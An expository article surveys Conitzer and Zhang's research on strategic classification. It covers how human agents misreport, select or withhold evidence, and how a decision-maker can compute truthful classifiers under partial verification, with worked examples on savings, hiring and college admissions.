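# Vincent Conitzer and Hanrui Zhang on Learning from Strategic Agents

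## Why data supplied by interested parties misleads a classifier

Strategic classification is the study of how to sort people or organisations into categories when they control part of the data and care about the result. A classifier is a rule, written by hand or fitted to past cases by a computer, that turns data into a decision such as accepting or rejecting an applicant. Machine learning ordinarily assumes that new cases will resemble past ones, but this assumption fails when applicants know the rule and adjust what they submit. Between 2019 and 2021 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Hanrui Zhang, often with Yu Cheng, published a series of papers on what a decision-maker can still achieve when this happens.

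Suppose a financial institution wants to offer a product to some customers and should choose them only by how much they have in savings. Customers prove their balance with a bank statement. They cannot inflate the figure, but they can lower it by moving money to another account before the statement date. Zhang and Conitzer (2021) use this example in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* to show that the ability to understate a balance can be harmless or can ruin the selection. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the standard mathematical account of learning from examples.) If the product is a loan secured against the savings, customers want to look as rich as possible, so they report their full balance. If a non-profit intends the product for people with low savings, everyone who wants it will understate their balance, and the selection becomes meaningless.

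Whatever set of statements the institution chooses to accept, it ends up enforcing a minimum balance. Suppose it accepts only statements for $5,000 or less. A customer with $80,000 can move $76,000 elsewhere and submit a statement for $4,000. If the institution instead requires at least $5,000, a customer with $3,000 has no way to qualify. If it accepts statements between $5,000 and $10,000, anyone with more than $10,000 can move the excess elsewhere, so the range works as a minimum of $5,000.

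### Principal, agent and report

The papers use terms from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people with private information. The institution is the *principal*, which makes the decision. The customer is the *agent*, who supplies the data and wants a favourable decision whatever the truth. His true balance is his *type*, and the statement he hands in is his *report*. In several of the papers, the evidence comes in pieces, such as test results or published articles, and each piece that a type generates is a *sample*. The *policy* is the rule, announced in advance, that determines which reports the principal accepts.

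The principal can still learn from reports because agents cannot claim just anything. If every type could pass for every other, all agents would submit whichever report did best and the principal would learn nothing. But as Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, a person in heavy debt with no job usually cannot imitate a wealthy one with a secure career. They use the term *partial verification* for settings where the principal can rule out some false reports but not all. The *reporting structure*, which later papers call a manipulation graph, lists which types can pass themselves off as which others. Zhang and Conitzer write x → x′ when type x can report x′. In the bank example, x → x′ holds exactly when x ≥ x′.

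A policy f assigns f(x′) = 1 if it accepts report x′ and 0 if not. An agent of type x is accepted whenever he can make some acceptable report, that is, whenever x → x′ and f(x′) = 1 for at least one x′. Zhang and Conitzer call the resulting division of types the *effective classifier*. The principal has to judge a policy by this division, since the types who are accepted may differ greatly from the reports the policy accepts.

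Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, note that credit scorers rely on keeping their policies secret, but give reasons to distrust secrecy as a defense against gaming. Information leaks, outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions, and regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Conitzer and Zhang likewise assume that agents know the policy and respond as well as they can.

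### Gaming a decision and corrupting the training data

An agent can distort his report when the principal is about to decide on him, or he can tamper with the past cases from which the principal learns the policy. Conitzer and Zhang study distorted reports and assume that no one tampers with the past cases. In *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, the principal fits a policy to accurate records, such as past customers' true savings and whether the product worked out for them, and new agents react to the policy only afterwards. Zhang and Conitzer justify treating the records as accurate by supposing that the people in them had no interest in manipulating the learning process. They grant that in many other settings the records would be manipulated too.

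The assumption is most plausible for a principal's first classifier. An institution that retrains on statements collected under its announced policy learns from balances that customers have already adjusted.

Shao (2024), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning under Social and Adversarial Data Sources*, makes a similar distinction. One half of her thesis covers strategic individuals, and the other includes attackers who insert correctly labelled examples into a training set so that the learner errs on cases the attackers choose.

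Motive matters as well as timing. In 2018 Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal analysed a model close to Zhang and Conitzer's, with clean past data and agents who could alter the features of new cases, but those agents were adversaries who always wanted the wrong label. A strategic agent wants a positive label, and when he deserves it, as he often does, he and the principal want the same thing. A principal can therefore sometimes gain by letting a deserving agent exaggerate, which would make no sense against an adversary.

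### The revelation principle and the chain of three types

Mechanism designers usually avoid reasoning about lies by relying on the *revelation principle*, the result that a truthful policy can achieve anything another policy achieves. A policy, or the classifier it amounts to, is *truthful* (incentive-compatible) if no agent gains by misreporting, meaning that f(x) ≥ f(x′) whenever type x can report x′ (written x → x′). In the usual argument, the new policy gives each type, for telling the truth, the outcome its best lie would have obtained under the original policy. If every type can report every other, no agent then has a reason to lie, because every outcome the new policy offers was already available to it under the original.

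Partial verification can break the argument, because an agent who could not tell the original big lie may be able to tell a smaller one. Suppose there are three types, where higher is better. Type 1 can imitate type 2, and type 2 can imitate type 3, but type 1 cannot imitate type 3. The principal wants to accept types 2 and 3 and reject type 1. Accepting reports of 2 and 3 fails, since type 1 can report 2. Accepting only reports of 3 gives the principal exactly the right result, because type 2 can falsely report 3 and be accepted, while type 1 cannot.

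No truthful policy can match it. A truthful policy that accepts type 2 must also accept type 1, and one that accepts type 3 must also accept type 2. It can therefore accept only nobody, type 1 alone, types 1 and 2, or everyone. If the three types are equally common, the best of these is to accept everyone, which gets a third of the decisions wrong.

The chain lacks *transitivity*, the property that if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. Zhang and Conitzer prove that in their setting the revelation principle holds exactly when reporting is transitive. Suppose reporting is transitive and some policy accepts type 2 when it reports 3. Any type that can imitate 2 can also report 3, so it can be accepted too. The effective classifier is therefore truthful, and the principal can announce it directly. If reporting is not transitive, the reporting structure contains a chain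 like the one above, and the policy that accepts only the top report produces a result that no truthful rule can.

Whether misreporting is transitive depends on the application. Understating a balance is transitive, since two reductions in a row amount to one larger reduction. *Strategic withholding*, which means leaving out true information such as a poor score, is also transitive, because anyone who can drop one item and then another can drop both. Imitation that takes effort tends not to be transitive, because each type can look a bit better than it is but not much better.

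In such cases the principal must choose between a policy that relies on exaggeration and a truthful one. Relying on exaggeration can be more accurate, but the best policy may be hard to compute. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer show that without the revelation principle, finding it is NP-hard (no fast general method exists unless a central conjecture of computer science is false), even with two outcomes and agents who all want the same thing. They give an efficient algorithm for finding the best truthful policy. Relying on exaggeration can also be unfair, because a policy that expects type 2 to exaggerate punishes a type 2 agent who doesn't know he is supposed to. Zhang and Conitzer remark that vulnerable communities are often the ones who don't know how to play the game, and compare this to the allocation of places at public schools, where wealthier parents tend to play it better.

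### Earlier work

The three-type chain goes back to economics in the 1980s. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied an agent whose available messages depend on his true characteristics, and characterised when the revelation principle holds. Their counterexample, which Strausz (2017) restates in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, has three types with the same powers of imitation as those in the chain. Their "nested range condition" is equivalent to transitivity. Singh and Wittman (2001) examined the condition's economic meaning and suggested that it may be too restrictive, which is a reason to take the chain seriously.

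Strausz thinks the revelation principle still holds if the evidence an agent must show is counted as part of the outcome. Type 2 then truthfully reports his type, and the mechanism requires him to produce the evidence that a type 3 would have. Type 1 could also claim to be type 2 but could not produce that evidence. In *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, a master's thesis that Conitzer supervised, Kephart (2017) concedes that the principle holds in this weak sense but finds it of little use to a designer, who must still solve the NP-hard problem of finding which evidence to request from which type. Kephart's objection seems decisive for anyone who wants to compute a policy, as Conitzer and Zhang do.

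Conitzer came to the topic through work on costly misreporting. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) assigns a cost to each misreport; partial verification is the special case in which every cost is zero or infinite. Its motivating cases include university admissions, insurance, and shoppers who erase their cookies so that a website will classify them as deserving a special offer. A 2016 paper by the same pair determined when the revelation principle still holds with such costs. If the principal can pay agents but must leave each as well off as before, the condition is a triangle inequality, meaning that a direct lie must cost no more than the combined cost of two successive lies that end in the same report.

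In an example from Kephart's thesis, Pam sells Beth a crate of produce that may be fresh, decent or rotten, and a sale is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make rotten produce look decent for 10, decent produce look fresh for 10, and rotten produce look fresh for 30. Beth wants anything that isn't rotten. If she accepts whatever looks decent or better, Pam spends 10 disguising a rotten crate and still gains 10. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will disguise a decent crate but not a rotten one, because that would cost her more than the sale is worth.

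This is the three-type chain with costs added. Zhang and Conitzer observe that when the only outcomes are yes and no, the principal can ignore the exact costs and treat a misreport as possible if it costs less than acceptance is worth. This simplification doesn't change who is accepted, but it leaves out what agents spend to get accepted, such as the 10 Pam pays to sell a decent crate that Beth wanted all along.

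Computer scientists mostly know the subject through Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant may then change his input at a cost. Jury scores by assigning the label that is correct for the *original* input. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost, so he changes his input only when doing so costs less than 2. In their opening example, a school learns that the number of books in a household predicts success, so parents buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

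Suppose admission is worth the price of 100 books to every family, and the school wants to admit families who own at least 150. It should require 249. A family with 150 books will buy the 99 it lacks, but a family with 149 would have to buy 100, which would cost as much as admission is worth. The school admits the families it wants, but many of them buy books they won't read.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient learning algorithms for a class of cost functions that includes the book example, and proved that for general costs even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), a study of predictions that change the data they are about, still uses their formulation of strategic classification as a game between Jury and Contestant. Conitzer and Zhang allow any reporting structure, and get efficient algorithms by requiring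 truthfulness instead of restricting the costs.

### The authors and their papers

Conitzer and Zhang were both at Duke University when the papers appeared. Conitzer is now a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, where he directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, and he heads technical AI engagement at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to Carnegie Mellon University's profile *Vincent Conitzer*. Zhang, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Conitzer, gives his present post as assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The series has six papers, each with its own question:

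- Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*, ask what policy a principal should set when the agent chooses which samples to show.
- Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, ask when a principal can tell good types from bad ones if agents can alter their samples or send only signals about them, and how many samples that takes.
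- *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (2021), by the same three, concerns samples that are costly to generate: what can a principal learn when the agent decides how many to produce?
- In *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), Zhang and colleagues take the reporting structure as given and ask how to compute the best policy.
- *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (2021), by Zhang and Conitzer alone, asks how many past cases a principal needs in order to learn a good policy.
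- Krishnaswamy, Li, Rein, Zhang and Conitzer, in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2021), ask how to train a classifier when applicants can hide some of their features, and test their methods on credit-approval records.

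## Setting an acceptance rule when the agent chooses the evidence

A professor wants his department to interview a job candidate. The chair has time to read only three of the candidate's papers and asks the professor, who knows them all, which three she should read. He picks the ones most likely to persuade her. Zhang and colleagues use this example to introduce their model in *When Samples Are Strategically Selected*. The professor is the agent, the chair is the principal, and the candidate makes no choices. The professor can't forge or edit a paper, but the three he picks may still be very different from the rest.

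In the model, the candidate's type is either good or bad. The type generates n independent samples, and the agent submits m of them. The principal announces a policy that lists the sets of m samples she will accept. Zhang and colleagues point out that paying the agent for accurate forecasts instead is often impractical or improper, or that the payment is often too small to outweigh his interest in the decision.

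### One sample out of fifty

Suppose the candidate has 50 papers, and the chair reads one that the professor picks and can tell only whether it is strong or weak. Each paper is strong with probability 5% for a good candidate and 0.5% for a bad one. If the chair accepts whenever she is shown a strong paper, a good candidate gets in with probability 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. A randomly drawn paper would have been of little use to her, since nearly all papers are weak, even those by good candidates. The professor's selection helps her here because the professor has searched all 50 papers for a strong one.

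Now suppose good candidates write strong papers 95% of the time and bad ones 5% of the time. Reading one random paper from each would separate them well. But almost every good candidate has at least one strong paper among 50, and so do 92% of the bad ones, so the same policy would accept nearly everyone.

The principal can fix this by adding a requirement unrelated to quality. Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring that the paper's 42nd letter be a vowel, or that a basketball player score a three-pointer while a girl eats popcorn in the background. If one paper in 20 meets the requirement, the policy accepts 91% of good candidates (the article prints 92%) and 12% of bad ones. The requirement leaves the professor an average of 2.5 papers to choose from. The result is still a little worse than using one random paper, because some good candidates have no eligible strong paper and some bad ones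 have several eligible papers to choose from.

Candidates might start writing papers to fit the requirement, so the principal should choose the requirement shortly before the decision. Zhang and colleagues prefer policies without random draws, partly because they are transparent and fair. But a rule about popcorn is close to a lottery, and a rejected candidate may not find it any fairer than one.

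### The likelihood-ratio rule

With more than two grades of evidence, the principal has to decide which samples are good enough. The *likelihood ratio* of a sample is its probability under the good type divided by its probability under the bad type. Zhang and colleagues prove that when m = 1 and the samples vary continuously, every policy worth considering accepts the samples whose ratio exceeds some threshold. (A policy is not worth considering if another does better on one kind of error and no worse on the other.)

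The proof swaps some accepted samples for rejected ones. Suppose a policy accepts some samples with a ratio of 2 and rejects others with a ratio of 3. It can stop accepting a small group of the first kind, which a good type produces with probability 0.006, and start accepting a group of the second kind that a good type produces with the same probability. A good type's chance of having an acceptable sample stays the same. A bad type produces the removed group with probability 0.003 and the added group with probability 0.002, so fewer bad types get in for any n.

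Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that a threshold on this ratio gives the best test when nobody selects the data. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) considers an agent who picks the test himself. If the principal offers him a suitable menu of contracts, he does best by choosing the one that amounts to a likelihood-ratio test.

If samples come in a few discrete grades and the policy can't randomise, finding a policy that meets given targets for both error rates is NP-hard even when n = m = 1. The principal has to choose which grades to accept within a fixed error allowance, as in the knapsack problem. Irrelevant details such as the 42nd letter remove this difficulty by making the samples effectively continuous, so she can accept only part of a grade.

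As n grows, the principal can restrict acceptance to a tiny region where the ratio is close to its maximum, r. If a good type expects λ of his samples to fall there, a bad type expects about λ/r. Their chances of having none are e^(−λ) and e^(−λ/r), so the acceptance rates p_g and p_b of good and bad types satisfy

p_g + (1 − p_b)^r = 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no deterministic policy does better in the limit. If 95% of a good type's papers are strong and 5% of a bad type's are, r is 19. A policy that accepts 95% of good types then also accepts 14.6% of bad ones, and a policy that accepts 99% of good types accepts 21.5% of bad ones.

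When the agent selects the evidence, the *total variation distance* between the good and bad types' distributions is a poor guide to how well the principal can tell the types apart. This distance, a common statistical measure, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the first example (5% against 0.5%) it is only 0.045, but r is 10, and a principal with a very large n who accepts 90% of good types accepts 21% of bad ones. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the distance is more than twice as large, but r is only 1.2, and she has to accept 85% of bad types to accept 90% of good ones.

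Requiring the agent to submit more samples makes errors less likely. For very large n, Zhang and colleagues construct a policy in which the principal picks a region where a good type expects m√r of his samples to fall and a bad type expects m/√r. The principal accepts only if all m submitted samples lie in that region. The probability of error, for either type, is at most exp(−½(1 − r^(−1/2))² m). With r = 19 and m = 10, the agent needs ten samples in the region, and a good type expects about 44 while a bad type expects 2.3. The bound on the probability of error is then about 5%, but the true probability is much lower, since a bad type would get ten such samples about once in 7,000 tries.

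### Which kinds of noise make selection useful

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, *Econometrica*, 2021) compares the highest few of many draws with the same number of random draws. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 draft, which they describe as limited to one submitted sample and two distributions of the same shape. The published article covers several samples and much more general distributions.

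Suppose a score is ability plus noise. Picking the best of many scores raises the reported score, which the principal can discount, but it also changes how much that score varies. With normal (bell-curve) noise, the best of many draws varies less than a single draw, so selection makes the score more informative. With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best of many varies more, and selection makes the score less informative. For one sample, Di Tillio and colleagues find that more selection always helps if −log F is log-concave and always hurts if it is log-convex, where F is the noise's cumulative distribution. Only the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, meets both conditions, so selection neither helps nor hurts there.

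With exponential noise, letting the agent choose the evidence can hurt the principal even when scores are fine-grained. This qualifies the earlier article, in which Zhang and colleagues blame the failure of their second example primarily on the coarseness of its two grades. Suppose the noise has mean 1 and good types are better by 2.94, which again makes r equal to 19. With one random score, the principal can accept every good type and only 5.3% of bad ones. If the agent picks the best of an unlimited number of scores, accepting even 95% of good types means accepting 14.6% of bad ones.

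The two articles agree for very large n. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, with additive noise, the principal learns the truth in the limit if and only if the likelihood ratio has no upper bound. If the ratio has an upper bound, their limiting distribution is Gumbel, and the acceptance rates calculated from it satisfy the same formula, p_g + (1 − p_b)^r = 1.

Di Tillio and colleagues also apply the theory to exams. In the French *agrégation*, which selects teachers, candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. For a pass-fail exam with normal noise, they calculate that an examiner learns less from three compulsory questions than from any two the candidate chooses out of five. Offering the choice also means she grades fewer answers, though she has to write more questions.

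### When the best samples are the wrong ones to ask for

If the agent must submit all n samples (m = n), the principal should multiply their likelihood ratios and accept when the product is high enough. When m is between 1 and n, asking for the m best samples is not always optimal. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent submits two of three samples.

Call the possible papers flawed, sound and outstanding. Good candidates never write a flawed paper; 10% of their papers are sound and 90% outstanding. For bad candidates the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. The likelihood ratios are therefore 0, 1 and 9. Four policies give these acceptance rates:

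| Accepted pairs | Good types accepted | Bad types accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Two outstanding | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Two outstanding, or two sound | 100% | 5.6% |
| Two outstanding, or one of each | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Any pair without a flawed paper | 100% | 10.4% |

The second policy accepts only matching pairs. It rejects a sound paper with an outstanding one, whose combined ratio is 9, but accepts two sound papers, whose combined ratio is 1. This makes sense because anyone with three papers and no flawed one has two that match. A candidate who can show a mixed pair but no matching one must therefore be hiding a flawed paper, and only bad candidates write those. Under this policy, a candidate with two sound papers and one outstanding one has to leave out the outstanding paper to be accepted.

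No other policy that accepts every good type accepts fewer bad ones. If the two types are equally common and the principal minds accepting a bad candidate as much as rejecting a good one, matching pairs and "two outstanding" are equally good. If she minds rejecting a good one more, matching pairs beat every policy under which the agent should send his best two.

The principal would not necessarily abandon such a policy once the papers arrived. According to *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020), Glazer and Rubinstein proved that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver of evidence follows the rule she would have committed to. Announcing the rule is still useful, because Hoefer and colleagues show that the worst equilibrium can leave her with half as much as she would get by committing to the rule.

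With several bad types, the principal may have to judge the samples together. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, good types produce a strong sample half the time, one bad type 99% of the time and another 1%. The agent has ten samples and submits two. A policy that accepts only one strong and one weak sample admits 99.8% of good types and under 10% of either bad type.

Even responding to the best policy can then be intractable for the agent. Suppose each paper rules out some of the bad types and the principal accepts only if the submitted papers rule out all of them. The agent has to find m papers that together rule out every bad type, which is the NP-hard "set cover" problem. This weakens the case for such a policy, because an agent who can't find his best submission may be rejected even though he has the evidence to be accepted. With m = 1 the difficulty disappears, and if the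 distributions are constant on each of a number of regions, the principal can use linear programming to decide what share of each region to accept, even with many good and bad types.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether the optimal policies for one good and one bad type have a natural structure when 1 < m < n, and whether an efficient algorithm can find them. Neither question seems to have a published answer. The nearest result is for a more general problem, in which each state of the world comes with an arbitrary list of evidence the agent can show. Hoefer and colleagues prove that in this problem it is NP-hard to guarantee a receiver appreciably more than half of the best achievable result. But Zhang and colleagues' problem has independent samples, and this extra structure might make it easier.

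### Uncertain piles and imperfect readers

The principal also has to know n. Under the 1-in-20 rule, a good candidate with ten papers gets in 39% of the time, and so does a bad one with 200. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies this problem for large datasets from which the sender can drop any observations. Senders with a lot of data and a poor case drop observations until the rest looks like a smaller dataset from a better case. They gain at the expense of senders with a good case but little data, who meet with suspicion even when they disclose everything.

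*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students on how people select and interpret evidence. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and drew as many as 50 lettered balls from it. He could show one or three of them to a receiver, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. In red urns, 45% of the balls had the letter A, compared with 10% in yellow urns.

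Most senders behaved roughly as the theory assumes, with 56% showing their best balls in at least four-fifths of the later rounds. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but held back when it was yellow, apparently because they disliked misleading people. These senders make a principal's job easier because their bad cases are easier to recognize.

Receivers did worse than senders. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is correct if senders always show an A. When he had picked the ball from 50, they put it at 64%. A yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so if every sender shows his best ball, an A is almost no evidence of red and the estimate should be close to 50%. Receivers were too optimistic even after allowing for the scrupulous senders. This is a practical argument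 for calculating a policy in advance instead of judging the evidence as it comes in.

### Letting agents decide how many tests to take

In *Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021), the agent produces samples one at a time by taking tests, rather than starting with a fixed set. He pays a cost c for each test and can stop whenever he likes. He knows his type, values acceptance at 1, and may leave out bad results. Applicants to American colleges are in a similar position because they can retake admission tests.

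A bad result can't hurt the agent and he can't recover the fees he has paid, so if the first test was worth taking, the next one is too. So he either never starts or continues until the principal accepts him. He starts only if the fee per test, c, times the expected number of tests is less than 1. To sort agents perfectly, the principal needs a policy and a fee under which good types expect to pay less than 1 in total and bad types expect to pay at least 1.

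Suppose good types pass a test 60% of the time and bad types 50%, the same rates at which selection from a large pile worked so badly. The principal accepts anyone who passes once or takes two tests, and charges 0.7 per test. A good type expects to take 1.4 tests and pay 0.98, so he enters. A bad type expects to take 1.5 tests and pay 1.05, so he stays away. Everyone who takes the second test is accepted whatever the result, so that test separates the types only through its effect on their expected costs.

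Zhang and colleagues prove that when the principal sets the fee, a policy of this form works for any two types whose results differ at all. No agent takes more than two tests, and no other perfectly accurate policy gets good types accepted sooner. If tests are compulsory, it takes about 265 of them to distinguish, with 95% reliability, an agent who passes 60% of the time from one who passes 50% of the time. As the types become more alike, the number of tests needed can grow with the inverse square of the total variation distance between them.

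The method relies on agents knowing what the principal does not. In the example, an agent enters if he thinks the chance that he is good exceeds 71%. A good agent with less confidence stays away, and an overconfident bad agent enters and is certain to succeed. The agents must also value acceptance almost equally. A bad agent who values it at 1.1 will accept a cost of 1.05, while a good agent who values it at 0.95 won't accept a cost of 0.98. If the cost is money, these differences may reflect wealth more than merit.

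Good types also keep only 0.02 of the 1 they gain from acceptance. Under a cheaper policy, the principal charges 0.5 per test and accepts agents once they pass, however many attempts they need. Good types then expect to pay 0.83. Bad types expect to pay exactly 1, which makes them indifferent, and Zhang and colleagues assume that indifferent agents leave. Among policies based on one result at a time, the lowest possible cost to good types is the smallest ratio of a result's probability under the bad type to its probability under the good type, here 0.5/0.6. The lower cost also leaves room for error, because the principal can adjust the fee to keep out bad types who value acceptance up to 1.2 times as much as good types do. But good types take more tests, 1.67 on average instead of 1.4, with no upper limit.

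*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) covers more than two types. A regulator announces a p-value threshold (a standard of statistical evidence), and a firm that knows how effective its product is decides whether to seek approval and how many samples to collect. The firm's expected gain rises with effectiveness, so the firms that don't seek approval are those with less effective products.

The principal can't always set the cost of a test, which may consist mostly of time or travel. Suppose each test costs 0.9, good types get result A or B equally often, and bad types always get B. If the principal accepts only A, good types expect to need two tests and stay away. If she accepts B as well, bad types enter. She can again use an irrelevant requirement, accepting every A but only the 85% of Bs that meet it. The expected cost of being accepted is then 0.97 for good types and 1.06 for bad types,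 so only good types enter.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with such continuous detail, perfect accuracy is always possible when each test costs a fixed fraction c of the value of acceptance, and that good types need at most 1/c tests, rounded down, plus one. When the two types can produce the same results, no perfectly accurate policy has a lower maximum. The maximum is 11 tests when c is 0.1 and 1,001 when c is 0.001. Two tests are enough only when c is more than 0.5.

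## Computing the best classifier when claims can be only partly verified

To compute the best policy, a principal must know which types can pass for which others. This was obvious in the bank example, but it is less so when agents build up a record over years and shape it to suit whoever will judge it. Zhang and colleagues study such records in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*. The agent turns each sample in his record into a *signal*, and the principal sees only the signals. A fixed list determines which samples can become which signals. An empty signal stands for a sample he leaves out, so the model covers withholding as well as alteration.

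### Counting the right publications

In their example, a university wants to hire a strong researcher in applied machine learning, but its hiring committee only counts each candidate's papers by conference. An idea can have theoretical interest, applied interest or both. COLT accepts any idea with theoretical interest, KDD any idea with applied interest, and NeurIPS all ideas. Each idea can go to only one conference.

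| Candidate | Theory only | Applied only | Both | Most he can send to COLT | Most he can send to KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applied | 10% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Strong theoretical | 40% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Weaker applied | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 90% |

If the strong applied researcher sends every idea to NeurIPS, the theorist can do the same, and the committee can't tell them apart. If the applied researcher sends as many ideas as possible to KDD, 90% appear there, while the theorist can place only 60% there. The committee should therefore count KDD papers, which gives it a margin of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

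Ordinary total variation distance compares two fixed distributions, but here the agents choose what to send. Zhang and colleagues define a *directed total variation distance* to allow for this. An agent of good type x chooses a distribution of signals, α, that he can produce, and an agent of bad type y responds with the closest distribution, β, that he can produce:

d(x, y) = max_α min_β TV(α, β).

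They prove that this distance equals the best margin the principal can get by choosing a set of signals and counting how many of them each agent sends, so she doesn't need a complicated scoring system to separate two types. With three conferences, there are only eight sets to try, and KDD alone best separates the applied researcher from the theorist.

The distance is directed because it depends on who is trying to stand out. The strong applied researcher can distinguish himself from the weaker one by sending 60% of his ideas to COLT, but the weaker one can't do the reverse, because the strong one can imitate him by treating some ideas that have both kinds of interest as merely applied.

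If the margin is ε, then 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² samples are enough to keep the probability of either error below δ. For a margin of 0.3 and an error probability of 5%, that is 67 ideas, and the committee can accept anyone who publishes at least three quarters of them at KDD. The bound is loose here, since the true probability of error is under 1%. A margin of 0.1 requires about 600 ideas. Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of samples has to grow with 1/ε², whatever the policy.

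The committee also has to keep out the weaker applied researcher, who can send as many papers to KDD as the strong one. Counting COLT papers would expose him, but it would favour the theorist. The committee can solve this by counting KDD papers in odd years and COLT papers in even years, and requiring enough of both. By the same formula, about 820 ideas are enough for the two tests together. At ten good ideas a year, a researcher would need about 82 years to have that many.

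When there are many signals, it is NP-hard even to decide whether any set of them separates two types. The problem becomes easy if agents can only degrade their samples, as when a musician crops a concert recording to the best part. The principal can then rely on agents to send unaltered samples, and can test for several bad types at once instead of one at a time. She can even guard against bad types she has never described, if she knows what the good type's samples look like.

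If d(x, y) is zero, type y can imitate type x indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues also prove a triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). Long-run imitation is therefore transitive. If z can imitate y and y can imitate x, both distances on the right are zero, so z can imitate x. The resulting reporting structure never contains the three-type chain, and the revelation principle holds. With a limited number of samples, the chain can occur because two differences that are each too small to detect may add up to a detectable one.

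### Applicants who can hide a low score

Once the principal knows the reporting structure, she can use the algorithm in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* to compute the best truthful classifier. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) use the two-outcome version, which they call MINCUT. Their motivating example is American college admission, where applicants can take the SAT, the ACT or both, and a college can't tell someone who took one test from someone who took both and hid a score.

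Suppose a college has 100 applicants:

| Scores | Qualified | Unqualified |
|---|---|---|
| Two high | 30 | 5 |
| One high, one low | 5 | 25 |
| One high, no other test taken | 20 | 15 |

The first and third groups are mostly qualified. If the college accepts them and rejects the second, it seems to make 25 errors by accepting 20 unqualified applicants and rejecting 5 qualified ones. But everyone in the second group will hide the low score and pass for a member of the third. The college then accepts all 100 applicants and makes 45 errors.

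A truthful classifier can accept the third group only if it also accepts the first two. The best such classifier accepts only applicants with two high scores and makes 30 errors. Accepting everyone who submits two scores would make 50 errors, and accepting nobody would make 55. Since hiding scores is transitive, no other policy can make fewer than 30 errors.

The graph for finding this classifier has a point for each group and two more points, a source and a sink. An edge runs from the source to each group, with a capacity equal to the number of unqualified applicants in the group. Another edge runs from each group to the sink, with a capacity equal to the number of qualified applicants. A *cut* divides the points into a source side and a sink side, and its capacity is the total capacity of the edges that run from the source side to the sink side. The college accepts the groups on the sink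 side, so each accepted group adds its number of unqualified applicants to the cut's capacity, and each rejected group adds its number of qualified ones.

Finally, an edge of infinite capacity runs from each group to every group it can imitate. If the college rejects the second group but accepts the third, the cut crosses one of these edges, so its capacity is infinite. The cuts with finite capacity therefore correspond exactly to the truthful classifiers, and the capacity of each cut is the number of errors its classifier makes. The minimum cut here has capacity 5 + 5 + 20 = 30. With three groups, every rule can easily be checked by hand, but standard algorithms find the minimum cut quickly even when there are thousands of groups.

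### Qualified people with missing data

The best rule rejects 20 qualified applicants who took only one test and did well. They would get in if nobody could hide a score. The college rejects them because it can't distinguish them from the 30 applicants who could hide a low score.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, and mention immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They call this "to some extent inevitable". If a college accepted an applicant who submitted nothing, everyone could get in by submitting nothing.

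That argument is right about applicants with no data, but the 20 in the example each have a high score. Whether the college should reject them depends on how it weighs the two kinds of error. If it considers rejecting a qualified applicant more than 1.6 times as bad as accepting an unqualified one, the best rule is to accept everyone. The college might also be able to find out from the testing companies who took both tests. It could then accept the first and third groups and make only 25 errors. So the harm results partly from the college's priorities and how much checking it is willing to do.

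Missing data can also lead to arbitrary distinctions. In an example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, the college would like to accept applicants with a single high score on either test. The best rule accepts those with only a high SAT score but rejects those with only a high ACT score. Accepting a lone ACT score would let in applicants who hid a low SAT score, and in this example they are a worse risk than those who hide a low ACT score.

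### More outcomes, and where the method stops

The general algorithm of Zhang and colleagues allows any number of outcomes, such as rejection, a place on the waiting list, acceptance, and acceptance with a scholarship. All agents must rank the outcomes in the same order. The principal specifies a cost for giving each outcome to each type and wants to minimize the total cost.

In the graph, each type now has a row of points from the worst outcome to the best, and where the cut crosses the row determines that type's outcome. Infinite edges between the rows ensure that if type A can imitate type B, A's outcome is at least as good as B's. With a small change to these edges, the algorithm can also handle misreports that reduce the agent's utility by a fixed amount.

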